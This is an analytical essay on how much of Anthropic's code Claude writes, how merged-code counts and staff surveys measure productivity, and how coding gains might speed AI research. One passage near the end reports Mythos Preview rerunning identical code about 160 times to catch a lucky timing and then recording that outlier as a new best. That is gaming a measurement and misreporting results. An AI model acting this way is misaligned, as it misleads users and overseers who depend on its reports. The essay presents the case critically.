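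For professional software in general, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. A few days before the deadline, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated, from industry surveys, that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence. A study in the journal Science, which Nolan described in January 2026, is better evidence, and it found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub, and less in other countries. The study must cover code written some time before it was published, so the share in January was probably higher. But even Google, which builds its own coding models, announced only 75% in April 2026, and ordinary companies were unlikely to be ahead of it.

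The share of code written by AI is less clear if hobby projects and experiments count as well. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025, or about 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people were still making 19 million of those by hand, they accounted for only 7% of the total, and AI could have been responsible for most of the other 93%. However, a commit may contain one line or ten thousand, and agents may commit more often than people do. These figures make it believable that AI was writing 90% of all new code by then, counting hobby projects and experiments, but they are weak evidence about the software that businesses depend on.

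The forecast that AI could be writing essentially all code within twelve months, by March 2026, had come true for Cherny and, if Krieger is right, for most of Anthropic's products, but not for the company's merged code as a whole.

### A seller's forecast

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so its leaders benefit when people believe that AI writes most code. In a Dreamforce recording published by Salesforce, a speaker from Anthropic mentions that Salesforce has just agreed to give Claude Code to all its engineers. The speaker then says, as part of a sales pitch, that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code and that Salesforce should be able to say the same "in very short order". By July 2025, *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) was already describing such percentages as a form of boasting among chief executives, including Benioff, who claimed that AI did up to half of all work at Salesforce. Investors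 are another audience for these figures. When Anthropic published its figure for merged code in June 2026, the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public (Nolan, 2026).

The errors are all overestimates, as one would expect from people with such an incentive. Amodei's 90% in October 2025 was far above Greenblatt's estimate for merged code. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" was above the spokesperson's range, and the leaders' "90% or more" was above the count of merged lines. Differences in definition explain some of this, but the executives kept choosing, or failing to rule out, the definition that gave the highest number. Unlike an outside forecaster, Anthropic could also raise its AI-written share by encouraging its staff to use its own coding tool.

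Yet the forecast was right about the direction of the change and much of its size. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits. When the forecast of 90% came a few weeks later, Krieger recalled, people "thought it was crazy". Within fifteen months the share had passed 80%. Encouraging staff to use the tool could not have raised the share that much if the tool had been bad at writing code that reviewers would accept.

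*Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, is a useful check because its writer had no product to defend and had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. On 13 March 2026 he conceded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines of code. He complained that Amodei had made it sound as if AI would simply take over the lines people used to write, when much of the new code was for apps and services that nobody would have built before. He had no measurements, so his verdict can't settle when AI reached 90%, but it does show how far a sceptic's expectations had moved.

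Anthropic's commercial interest in selling coding tools is a good reason to discount the timing and exact percentages in its leaders' forecasts, but not to dismiss the trend. By May 2026, someone who had ignored the March 2025 forecast because of that interest would have been further from the truth than someone who had believed it and added a year.

### Why clear terms matter

Greenblatt worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making predictions, and he made a point of praising Amodei for making one. He wanted more forecasts about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria and about things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI will be able to do by itself and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers. He thought this was especially important because Anthropic was predicting extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Nearer-term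 predictions let outsiders check how reliable a company's judgement is before such a drastic prediction can be tested.

The 2025 forecast would have been easier to check if it had been more specific. For example, Amodei could have said there was a 65% chance that, by 10 September 2025, Claude would be writing at least 90% of the lines Anthropic merged in a month, excluding automatically generated files. Anthropic could then have checked its records and announced that this hadn't happened. Instead, a chatbot gave the forecast an F in September and Amodei called it "absolutely true" in October. Either verdict could be defended, depending on what "the code" meant.

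At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted, in Nolan's account, that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. "Might" again makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, and "most or all" covers anything from 51% to 100%. To judge it, someone would have to decide which companies count, which tasks make up an engineer's job, and how much help a person may give before a task no longer counts as AI's work.

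## Counts of merged code at Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders mostly spoke off the cuff when they said how much of its code Claude wrote. In June 2026 the company published figures from its own code records in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* noted that Anthropic had not shared such internal data before. The two main figures are Claude's share of merged lines and the number of lines merged per engineer. With both, outsiders can estimate whether Claude has replaced the code people used to write or added to it, which they can't do for Google.

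### Claude's share of merged lines

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counts the lines merged to production (the software it runs) and divides the number it can attribute to Claude by the total. The rest, just under 20% in May, includes lines people typed, generated files, and lines Claude wrote that the attribution system failed to trace. The footnote doesn't describe the rules for attributing lines, which may be the same matching rules Anthropic uses on its customers' dashboard.

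Generated files and untraced lines both make Claude's measured share too low. If five of every 100 merged lines come from a code generator and another five are Claude's but untraced, a measured 80% means Claude wrote 85 of the 95 lines that didn't come from the generator, or 89%. Anthropic didn't say how large either group was, so the true share could be anywhere from just over 80% to well above 90%.

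The leaders' figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code, and Claude presumably writes a larger share of that code than of merged code. If Claude writes all of the unmerged code, raising the total from 80% to 90% would take as much unmerged code as merged code, since 80 of 100 merged lines plus 100 of 100 unmerged lines makes 180 of 200. If Claude writes 95% of the unmerged code, it would take twice as much unmerged code as merged code. Researchers who run many small experiments could easily produce that much, and the attribution gaps would reduce the amount needed. The two figures are therefore compatible, but only the 80% figure comes from a count. The Decoder put the higher figure in its headline and both in the article.

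On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of its most capable public model with different safeguards. Anthropic said at the time that Claude now wrote more than 90% of the changes to its core codebase, according to *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

That is probably a real increase, but the two figures may use different units. If Claude makes nine changes of ten lines each and a person makes one change of 60 lines, Claude has written 90% of the changes and 60% of the lines. If agents make the largest changes, Claude's share of lines could instead be higher than its share of changes. A "core" codebase may also leave out some of what Anthropic counted in May. If the two figures measure the same thing, the ratio of Claude's lines to all other lines rose from 4:1 to 9:1 in about six months.

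### Eight times as much code per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount merged per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began working on their own for longer periods.

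Most of the increase came in 2026. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, which measures what AI models can do, puts quarterly output at 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic published its piece before the second quarter had ended. Kwa calculates that if the eightfold figure came from roughly the first half of that quarter and the trend continued, output would have been over ten times the old level by the end of June.

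*When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025 in its introduction and with 2024 in its main text. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so a 2024 baseline is equivalent to the 2021–2024 baseline Kwa describes. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of that year. The five-year average could then be at most about 1.3 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be up to 10.4 times the 2024 level. The introduction probably means "until 2025", because the main text's more detailed statement and Kwa's reading of the graph both fit a baseline that ends in 2024.

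The word "typical" is also imprecise. The graph shows the average amount of code per active contributor, meaning anyone who has authored merged code in the past twelve months, and a few people running many agents can raise that average a lot. If nine engineers merge four times as much as before and a tenth merges 44 times as much, the average is eight times, but nobody in the group is near it. The definition can also lower the figure, since salespeople who start merging an occasional small fix with Claude's help would count as contributors.

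Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a March survey, its research staff put their own gain at around fourfold. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. It also says its staff don't fully agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. In a highlighted summary on the same page, Anthropic states this as fact without mentioning the disagreement, and The Decoder quoted that summary.

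Claude may also use more lines to do the same job. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade developers to use AI on each task. Among the ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds, tasks done with AI had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines as tasks done without it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 times. The trial was small and used much older models, so the adjusted figure is mainly illustrative. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, since AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

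It is harder to tell whether the extra code ends up in anything people use. The economist DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times showing that coders created or edited almost 300% more files, but submitted only 150% more work for review and put out 30% more full releases, while downloads didn't increase at all. Merging happens between review and release. If Anthropic's gains shrank by the same proportion between those steps, eight times as much merged code would mean about four times as many releases. There is no particular reason to expect Anthropic to match these figures, and a release can contain more than it used to, but a count of merged lines can't rule out a loss of that size.

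### Added work and replaced work

The share and the volume can be combined. If an engineer's output in 2024 was 1, output in the second quarter of 2026 was 8, and everything that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude comes to

remainder = 8 × (1 − Claude's share)

| Claude's share | Claude's lines | All other lines |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 87.5% | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Claude's share of merged code in May was more than 80%, so the non-Claude code merged per engineer was less than 1.6 times the total merged per engineer in 2024. If the share was 90% or more, it was at most 0.8 times that total. Non-Claude code per engineer exceeds the 2024 total only if Claude's share is below 87.5%.

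People wrote nearly all of the code in 2024, apart from generated files, so Claude can have replaced at most about one unit of human code, the amount produced that year. At an 80% share, Claude wrote 6.4 units, so at least 5.4 of them, or 84%, came on top of what engineers used to produce. This holds even if people at Anthropic have stopped typing code. With Kwa's figure of 4.4 times the old output, which allows for wordiness, 3.4 of the 4.4 units, or 77%, are still extra.

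According to Kwa, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in the last quarter of 2025, when total output was 2.5 times the 2024 level. The code not credited to Claude was therefore less than 1.25 times the 2024 level, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was at most 1.6 times that level. So this code doesn't seem to have grown far beyond the 2024 level, while Claude's output rose from more than 1.25 times that level to at least 6.4 times.

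The remainder includes generated files and Claude's untraced lines as well as code typed by people. Both may well have grown along with the total, so the remainder doesn't establish that people are typing as much as before. If those two categories make up half of a remainder of 1.6 units, people are typing 0.8 units, slightly less than in 2024. If they make up nearly all of it, people are typing almost nothing. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months.

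The calculation is also rough because it applies a company-wide share to a figure for output per engineer. If a few heavy users of agents produce much of Claude's code, an ordinary engineer's share and output may both be lower than the table's. The share is for May and the output is for a whole quarter, which matters little, but the 90% figure dates from November, when output may have been higher. If output had reached twelve times the 2024 level by then, a 90% share would leave a remainder of 1.2 instead of 0.8. If "changes" in November meant something other than lines, the last row of the table doesn't describe Anthropic in November.

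None of this overturns the main result, which depends mostly on the eightfold increase. Even if the real increase were only threefold, two thirds of the code would be additional. Claude has therefore mainly added code at Anthropic, and it would be useful to know what that code is for.

Anthropic's best example is from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix, which is believable for bugs in unfamiliar code. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it added AI-written code without reducing the amount people wrote.

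Fixing these bugs was presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, since the company had left them alone. The engineer thought it was worth the hours spent overseeing Claude, so the value lies somewhere between the two, but Anthropic didn't report how many hours that was. Still, a thousandfold fall in errors is better evidence than any number of lines, because it is a result rather than an amount of text. How much it mattered depends on how common the errors were to begin with, which Anthropic also didn't report.

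Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which accompanied the November release, similarly says the new models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Such migrations would add a great many merged lines that, again, nobody would have written by hand.

### From merged code to research output

Anthropic's researchers don't produce eight times as much research because the company merges eight times as much code. Coding is only part of their job. Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure does imply, using a standard formula from economics (the Cobb–Douglas production function) that combines two inputs into one output:

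research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, and code output grows by a factor of 8, research output grows by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and gets a factor of 2.83 for research output.

The result depends heavily on β. A researcher who used to spend a quarter of the day coding gets 1.7 times the output, and one who spent three quarters of it coding gets 4.8 times. The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributes code, including product engineers, so researchers' code output may have grown more or less than that.

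Even if AI made coding instant, the time saved could at most double the output of a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. Kwa's formula gives a multiplier above 2 because it also includes the value of the extra code, for example in building better tools or running checks that used to be too much trouble.

Kwa supports this assumption by considering what would happen if extra code were useless without a matching amount of thinking, reading and discussion. Even if writing code took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spend on that other work, so they would need at most twice as much code as before. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much. Kwa infers that the extra code must be useful to them, or they wouldn't bother with it. When he varies how well code can substitute for other work across a wide range of plausible values, his estimate stays within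 about 3% of 2.83.

But the inference only works if people produce code because it helps research. A LessWrong commenter pointed out to Kwa that the argument may simply assume that no code is wasted, and Kwa accepts that some of it could be. His colleagues at METR use agents to make things they would never have built by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Writing code with agents can also be fun, and people may do more of it than is good for their research.

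When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, his estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to about 2. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central value for the effect of coding agents alone. He also warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude, rather than a second person, checked the mathematics.

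If researchers become 2.5 times as productive, the company's AI progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which overall progress grows with the 0.55th power of researchers' output if computing power stays the same. Under this formula, multiplying output by 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on its Mythos Preview model, which put the overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling and described it as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic hasn't published how it reached that conclusion, so the agreement is only mild support for Kwa's model.

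### Research that leaves no merged code

Merged code is a good record of some parts of AI research and a very poor record of others. A team will merge thousands of lines when it builds a new training system, a data pipeline or a set of tests for models, but it may merge nothing after spending a month finding out that an idea doesn't work.

Suppose a researcher wants to try ten changes to how a model learns. Claude writes a script for each one and runs it. Nine fail and the tenth works, so the researcher merges the 30 lines that add it to the main training code. The count of merged code includes those 30 lines, but not the ten scripts, the choice of what to try, or the judgement that the tenth result wasn't a fluke. The 30 lines would look the same in Anthropic's records if Claude had thought of all ten ideas and picked the winner itself.

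Counts of merged code can also understate the value of debugging. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. Turning off a flag might take one line of code, so this fix would barely add to the count despite its importance to model training, while the 800 API fixes would add noticeably to it.

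Because Claude's share of merged code leaves out so much research, it can understate or overstate Claude's effect on research. Claude could be speeding up experiments enormously without raising the share at all. The share could also reach 95% through product features and overdue repairs while research went on much as before. Anthropic doesn't report research and product code separately, which would be one of the simplest ways to make its figures more informative.

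The share also becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. Output per engineer more than tripled from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, but Claude's share couldn't have doubled, because it was already above half when that period began. Generated files limit the share further. If they make up 5% of merged lines, the measured share can never exceed 95%. A rise from 91% to 93% could mean that people were typing less, that the attribution system had improved, or that there were fewer generated files that month.

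Claude's share of merged code can't exceed 100%, but output per engineer can keep growing after the share levels off, at least until human review limits how much code Anthropic can merge. However, output per engineer can't show a change in who makes the decisions. An engineer who specifies every change and an engineer who tells Claude to find something worth improving could both merge eight times as much code as in 2024, with Claude writing 98% of it.

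## Staff surveys on use, delegation and output

The staff who ask Claude for this extra code have some idea whether it was worth writing, and Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times. In August 2025, they estimated that Claude let them get 50% more done. By March 2026, a typical researcher estimated that it let them produce about four times as much. However, people are poor judges of their own speed, and "four times the output" can mean several quite different things.

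### The August 2025 survey

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Of these, 68 responded to posts in internal chat channels. The survey team also picked 20 teams and wrote directly to 207 people, of whom 64 answered. It then interviewed the first 53 people who responded.

Both methods probably favoured people with strong feelings about Claude. The answers also weren't anonymous, because the first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Some staff may have overstated how useful Claude was because they were reporting to their employer on its main product. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

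On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. Anthropic describes this as a more than twofold increase in both measures. The reported boost did more than double, but this implies only a 25% rise in total output, since someone who would produce 100 units of work without Claude went from 120 to 150.

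Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that were too much trouble to do by hand. If 59% of all work involved Claude, about 16% of all work was extra, or roughly 24 of the 150 units. People would have done the other 126 units anyway. About half of the claimed gain therefore seems to have come from doing new things, though this calculation is rough because it treats a share of work as a share of output.

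The averages also look more precise than the answers behind them. The questionnaire offered bands 20 points wide, and the highest answer for productivity was "more than 100%", which 14% of respondents chose. Someone whose output had slightly more than doubled would give the same answer as someone whose output had quadrupled. If Anthropic counted all of the 14% as having exactly doubled their output, but they had quadrupled it, the true average gain was 78% rather than 50%.

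Anthropic says that a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code roughly supports the survey. That increase is larger than the gain staff reported even relative to working without AI, and pull requests can be any size, so the two figures support only the conclusion that output rose a good deal.

For almost every kind of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more, so most of the gain seems to have come from higher output rather than time saved. Some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. A few had to clean up its code, for example "when I vibe code myself into a corner", that is, after letting Claude write code without following it closely. Another respondent spent longer because Claude made it possible to keep working on tasks that would once have been hopeless.

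### Constant use and little full delegation

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, though they reported using it in 59% of their work. These figures are compatible because use includes tasks where Claude does only part of the work, while full delegation means leaving the task to Claude. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have allowed for light checking in their definition of full delegation, while others allowed for none.

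If an engineer with failing tests asks Claude for a fix, reads the edits, rejects two and merges the rest, Claude has taken part in the whole task, but the engineer hasn't fully delegated any of it. Claude may still have written every line. A team that always worked this way could report 100% use, 0% full delegation and a 100% AI-written share.

The lowest answer option was 0–20%, so someone who wouldn't trust Claude with any work would have given the same answer as someone who would hand over half a day's work each week.

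Interviewees said they handed over work when checking it was much easier than doing it, when mistakes would do little harm, or when the task was largely separate from the rest of the codebase. They also handed over work that bored them. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Interviewees kept high-level planning for themselves, as well as design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the company. Sometimes they kept a task because explaining it would take too long. One person didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than about ten minutes, and another knew the team's code so well that writing a good enough prompt took longer than writing the code.

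One engineer sent "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" straight to Claude and did conceptually difficult work by hand. If researchers generally did the same, counts of merged code omit the kind of code they delegated most readily.

Some interviewees worried that by no longer writing code themselves, they would lose the skill needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose, and said only an experienced person would have recognised it as a problem. Other interviewees were less concerned about losing their skills, and one deliberately did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

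In August 2025, Anthropic staff were delegating many execution decisions to Claude, usually checking the result, and keeping most planning decisions for themselves. They expected this to change, and many called the boundary a moving target. The session logs Anthropic published with the survey already showed more requests for help with planning than six months earlier. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. This greatly increases how much a researcher can try, but it is little evidence of autonomy unless Claude also chose the problem or decided which approach had worked.

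### The fourfold estimate of March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, who by then were using Mythos Preview. It asked how much they produced with the model compared with what they would produce without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer, a measure of uplift from AI, was around four times as much.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reported a wide range of answers, with a geometric mean of about four. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so one person who claims a fiftyfold gain affects it less than an ordinary average. The median is close to the geometric mean, so the result is unlikely to come from a few enthusiasts.

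| Period | Respondents | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 times (mean) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5 times (mean) |
| Early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| March 2026, with Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | About 4 times (median) |

The rise is steep, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. The surveys covered different groups, and the highest option in August 2025 was "more than 100%", so nobody could have answered "four times". Some of the August respondents may already have felt that their output had tripled.

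Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the median. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties or their own biases. It still finds the overall claim plausible, and believes a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI. It refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card for more on the method.

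In a much smaller survey, Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. The weaknesses staff listed included poor taste and difficulty managing an ambiguous task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

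The Opus 4.7 system card included a longer survey about Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog review of the card, Zvi was struck by the "extreme gap" between what respondents thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Respondents gave it an almost even chance of managing ambiguous week-long tasks by then, and a higher chance of managing clearly specified ones. Most still didn't expect it to completely replace an entry-level employee.

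A model that quadruples a researcher's output but can't do a junior researcher's job fits the pattern from August. That job includes noticing that a result looks wrong and working out what the team needs next. If a senior colleague does those parts, Claude can do much of the rest.

### What "four times" might mean

When the fourfold figure first appeared in April, Anthropic hadn't published the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the number meant or how far Anthropic believed it. Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. The other part is harder to settle, because people use "productivity uplift" for at least four different things:

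- **Serial labour acceleration:** how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally well off with no AI.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times more employees the company would need, with the same mix of skills, to be equally well off with no AI.
- **Current work acceleration:** how many times longer last week's work would have taken with no AI.
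- **Fraction of work done by AI:** for example, the AI-written share of code.

Work acceleration and the gain in useful output can differ greatly for the same person. Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week and spends 20 hours on meetings, reading and thinking, with no help from Claude. Another 10 hours go on necessary code that would have taken 30 hours by hand, and the last 10 go on dashboards and tidying up that would have taken 100. The same week's work would take 150 hours without AI, so current work acceleration is 3.75, close to the median in Anthropic's poll. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and tidying up. The necessary work alone would have taken 50 hours, so completing it within a 40-hour week is a gain of 25%, plus whatever the dashboards and tidying up are worth.

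Anthropic tried to exclude extra work by asking about projects that people would have been working on regardless. This only partly works, because much of the extra work happens inside those projects. For example, an experiment that would have been run anyway may now include a chart that nobody would have drawn by hand.

Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview accelerated serial labour by about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give an answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Redwood stated that it had low confidence in this guess, so the guess can't refute the poll, but it does show how much the answer depends on the definition. If the post's author came to believe that serial labour acceleration was 4x, his median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years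 away to about 1.3 years.

Some evidence also suggests that early impressions of Mythos Preview were too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic warns that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

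### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from METR's 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, the same trial that suggested AI makes code wordier. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had cut the time they spent on tasks by about 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 20%.

These developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's survey estimates by the same factor would eliminate the August 2025 gain and reduce the March 2026 estimate from 4 to about 2.7. This illustrates how large the error could be, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error. The developers in the trial knew their codebases extremely well, had little experience with AI tools and were using models from early 2025.

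Anthropic argues that its staff are also better at choosing which tasks to give AI. METR had linked the slowdown to large, complex codebases and to developers' unwritten knowledge, and Anthropic's employees said they avoided using Claude in those situations. The argument has some force, but METR let its developers use AI without requiring it. They too could have avoided using it on unsuitable tasks, and evidently didn't recognise which tasks those were.

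The measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a later METR survey, a wide range of engineers and researchers reported around twofold uplift from AI. By then, according to Kwa, developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't run another randomised trial. That unwillingness suggests the tools had improved, though people can also prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. There is still reason to doubt self-reports, since no later trial has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

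In February 2026 METR tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. For each transcript, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. METR told the model to ignore failed attempts, abandoned tasks and time spent setting up agents. METR estimated the time staff actually spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. It then divided the estimated time without AI by the estimated time staff spent.

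Suppose someone sends messages in three of these ten-minute windows, and the model estimates that an engineer would have needed two hours to produce the result. The saving is 120 / 30, or fourfold. If the person supervised two sessions during the same three windows, the total is still 30 minutes. But half an hour spent reading Claude's code without sending a message adds nothing to the total, which could make the saving look too large.

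The seven people had time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times on work done with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on their real uplift, partly because the model estimated a longer time than people did in most of 34 test cases. Staff would also often be faster than a generic engineer because they know their own specialities. Some of the work also had little value. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work they wouldn't have done without AI.

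When METR asked some of the staff in 2026 how much faster Claude Code had made them, all of their answers were below a language model's estimates from their transcripts. This is the reverse of the 2025 trial, in which people felt faster than they were. But the model's estimates were guesses, not measured times, so the 2026 result doesn't show that developers had started to underestimate their speedup.

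The person with the highest saving usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The 2025 trial had developers do one task at a time, so it couldn't have captured a gain from running several agents at once. That gain may therefore be one real change since then, though the tasks people add to keep a second agent running may be the ones that matter least.

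### From faster coding to a faster researcher

Even an accurate figure for Claude Code sessions would cover only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a project used to take one unit of time, and a fraction f of that time went on tasks that AI now makes k times faster. Those tasks take f/k instead of f. Everything else still takes 1 − f, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/k, and

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

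This is Amdahl's law, which engineers originally used to calculate how much a computer program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. The earlier formula for an engineer who has AI do 90% of the coding is the case where k = 10. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
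|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

For the first researcher to become four times faster overall, everything other than coding would also have to go about 2.9 times faster. Claude does help with some of that work. In the August 2025 interviews, one employee sent 80% to 90% of questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. But a nearly threefold speed-up in meetings, reading and deciding what to try seems unlikely, which is a good reason to doubt that the March median describes the whole job.

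The value of f is easy to get wrong because it is the share of time that coding took before AI, not the share it takes now. METR gives the example of a researcher who now spends four hours a day coding with Claude, at a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so f is 80% and the speed-up is 2.5. If coding had taken only half of the researcher's time before AI, the speed-up would be 1.6.

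The 2.5 estimate also assumes the researcher needed all 16 hours' worth of code. Amdahl's law describes finishing a fixed amount of work sooner, but Anthropic's staff mostly report doing more work. Kwa's model accounts for this by letting people divide their time differently when coding gets faster, and it gives a higher estimate. In his model, the eightfold increase in merged code could mean that coding is 23 times faster and now takes 17% of people's time, or that it is 4.2 times faster and takes 95%. Surveys could easily help settle this, but the August 2025 questionnaire asked whether people spent more or less time on each kind of task, not how much of their week each one took.

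Amdahl's law also applies to whole organisations. Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck when its staff began producing more code, and that employees using capable models came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. So individual employees can truthfully report large gains while the company speeds up much less.

### From more output to faster progress

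Higher output doesn't always mean that a researcher has learned more. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded one unusually fast result as a new best. The extra runs contributed nothing, although a count of experiments would make the session look extremely productive.

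Computing power also limits research, so even useful output doesn't translate directly into faster AI progress. Anthropic accepted the fourfold survey result as consistent with its own experience but estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It thought a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

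Redwood Research considers this far too low. It uses the same 0.55th power as Kwa, but applies it only to algorithms, which it takes to account for two thirds of AI progress. Larger training runs account for the other third, which faster researchers don't affect:

AI progress = (2/3) × acceleration^0.55 + 1/3

A fourfold acceleration then makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress requires an acceleration of about 5.3 times. Redwood Research isn't sure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold acceleration makes progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. The low end matches the figure implied by Anthropic's estimate.

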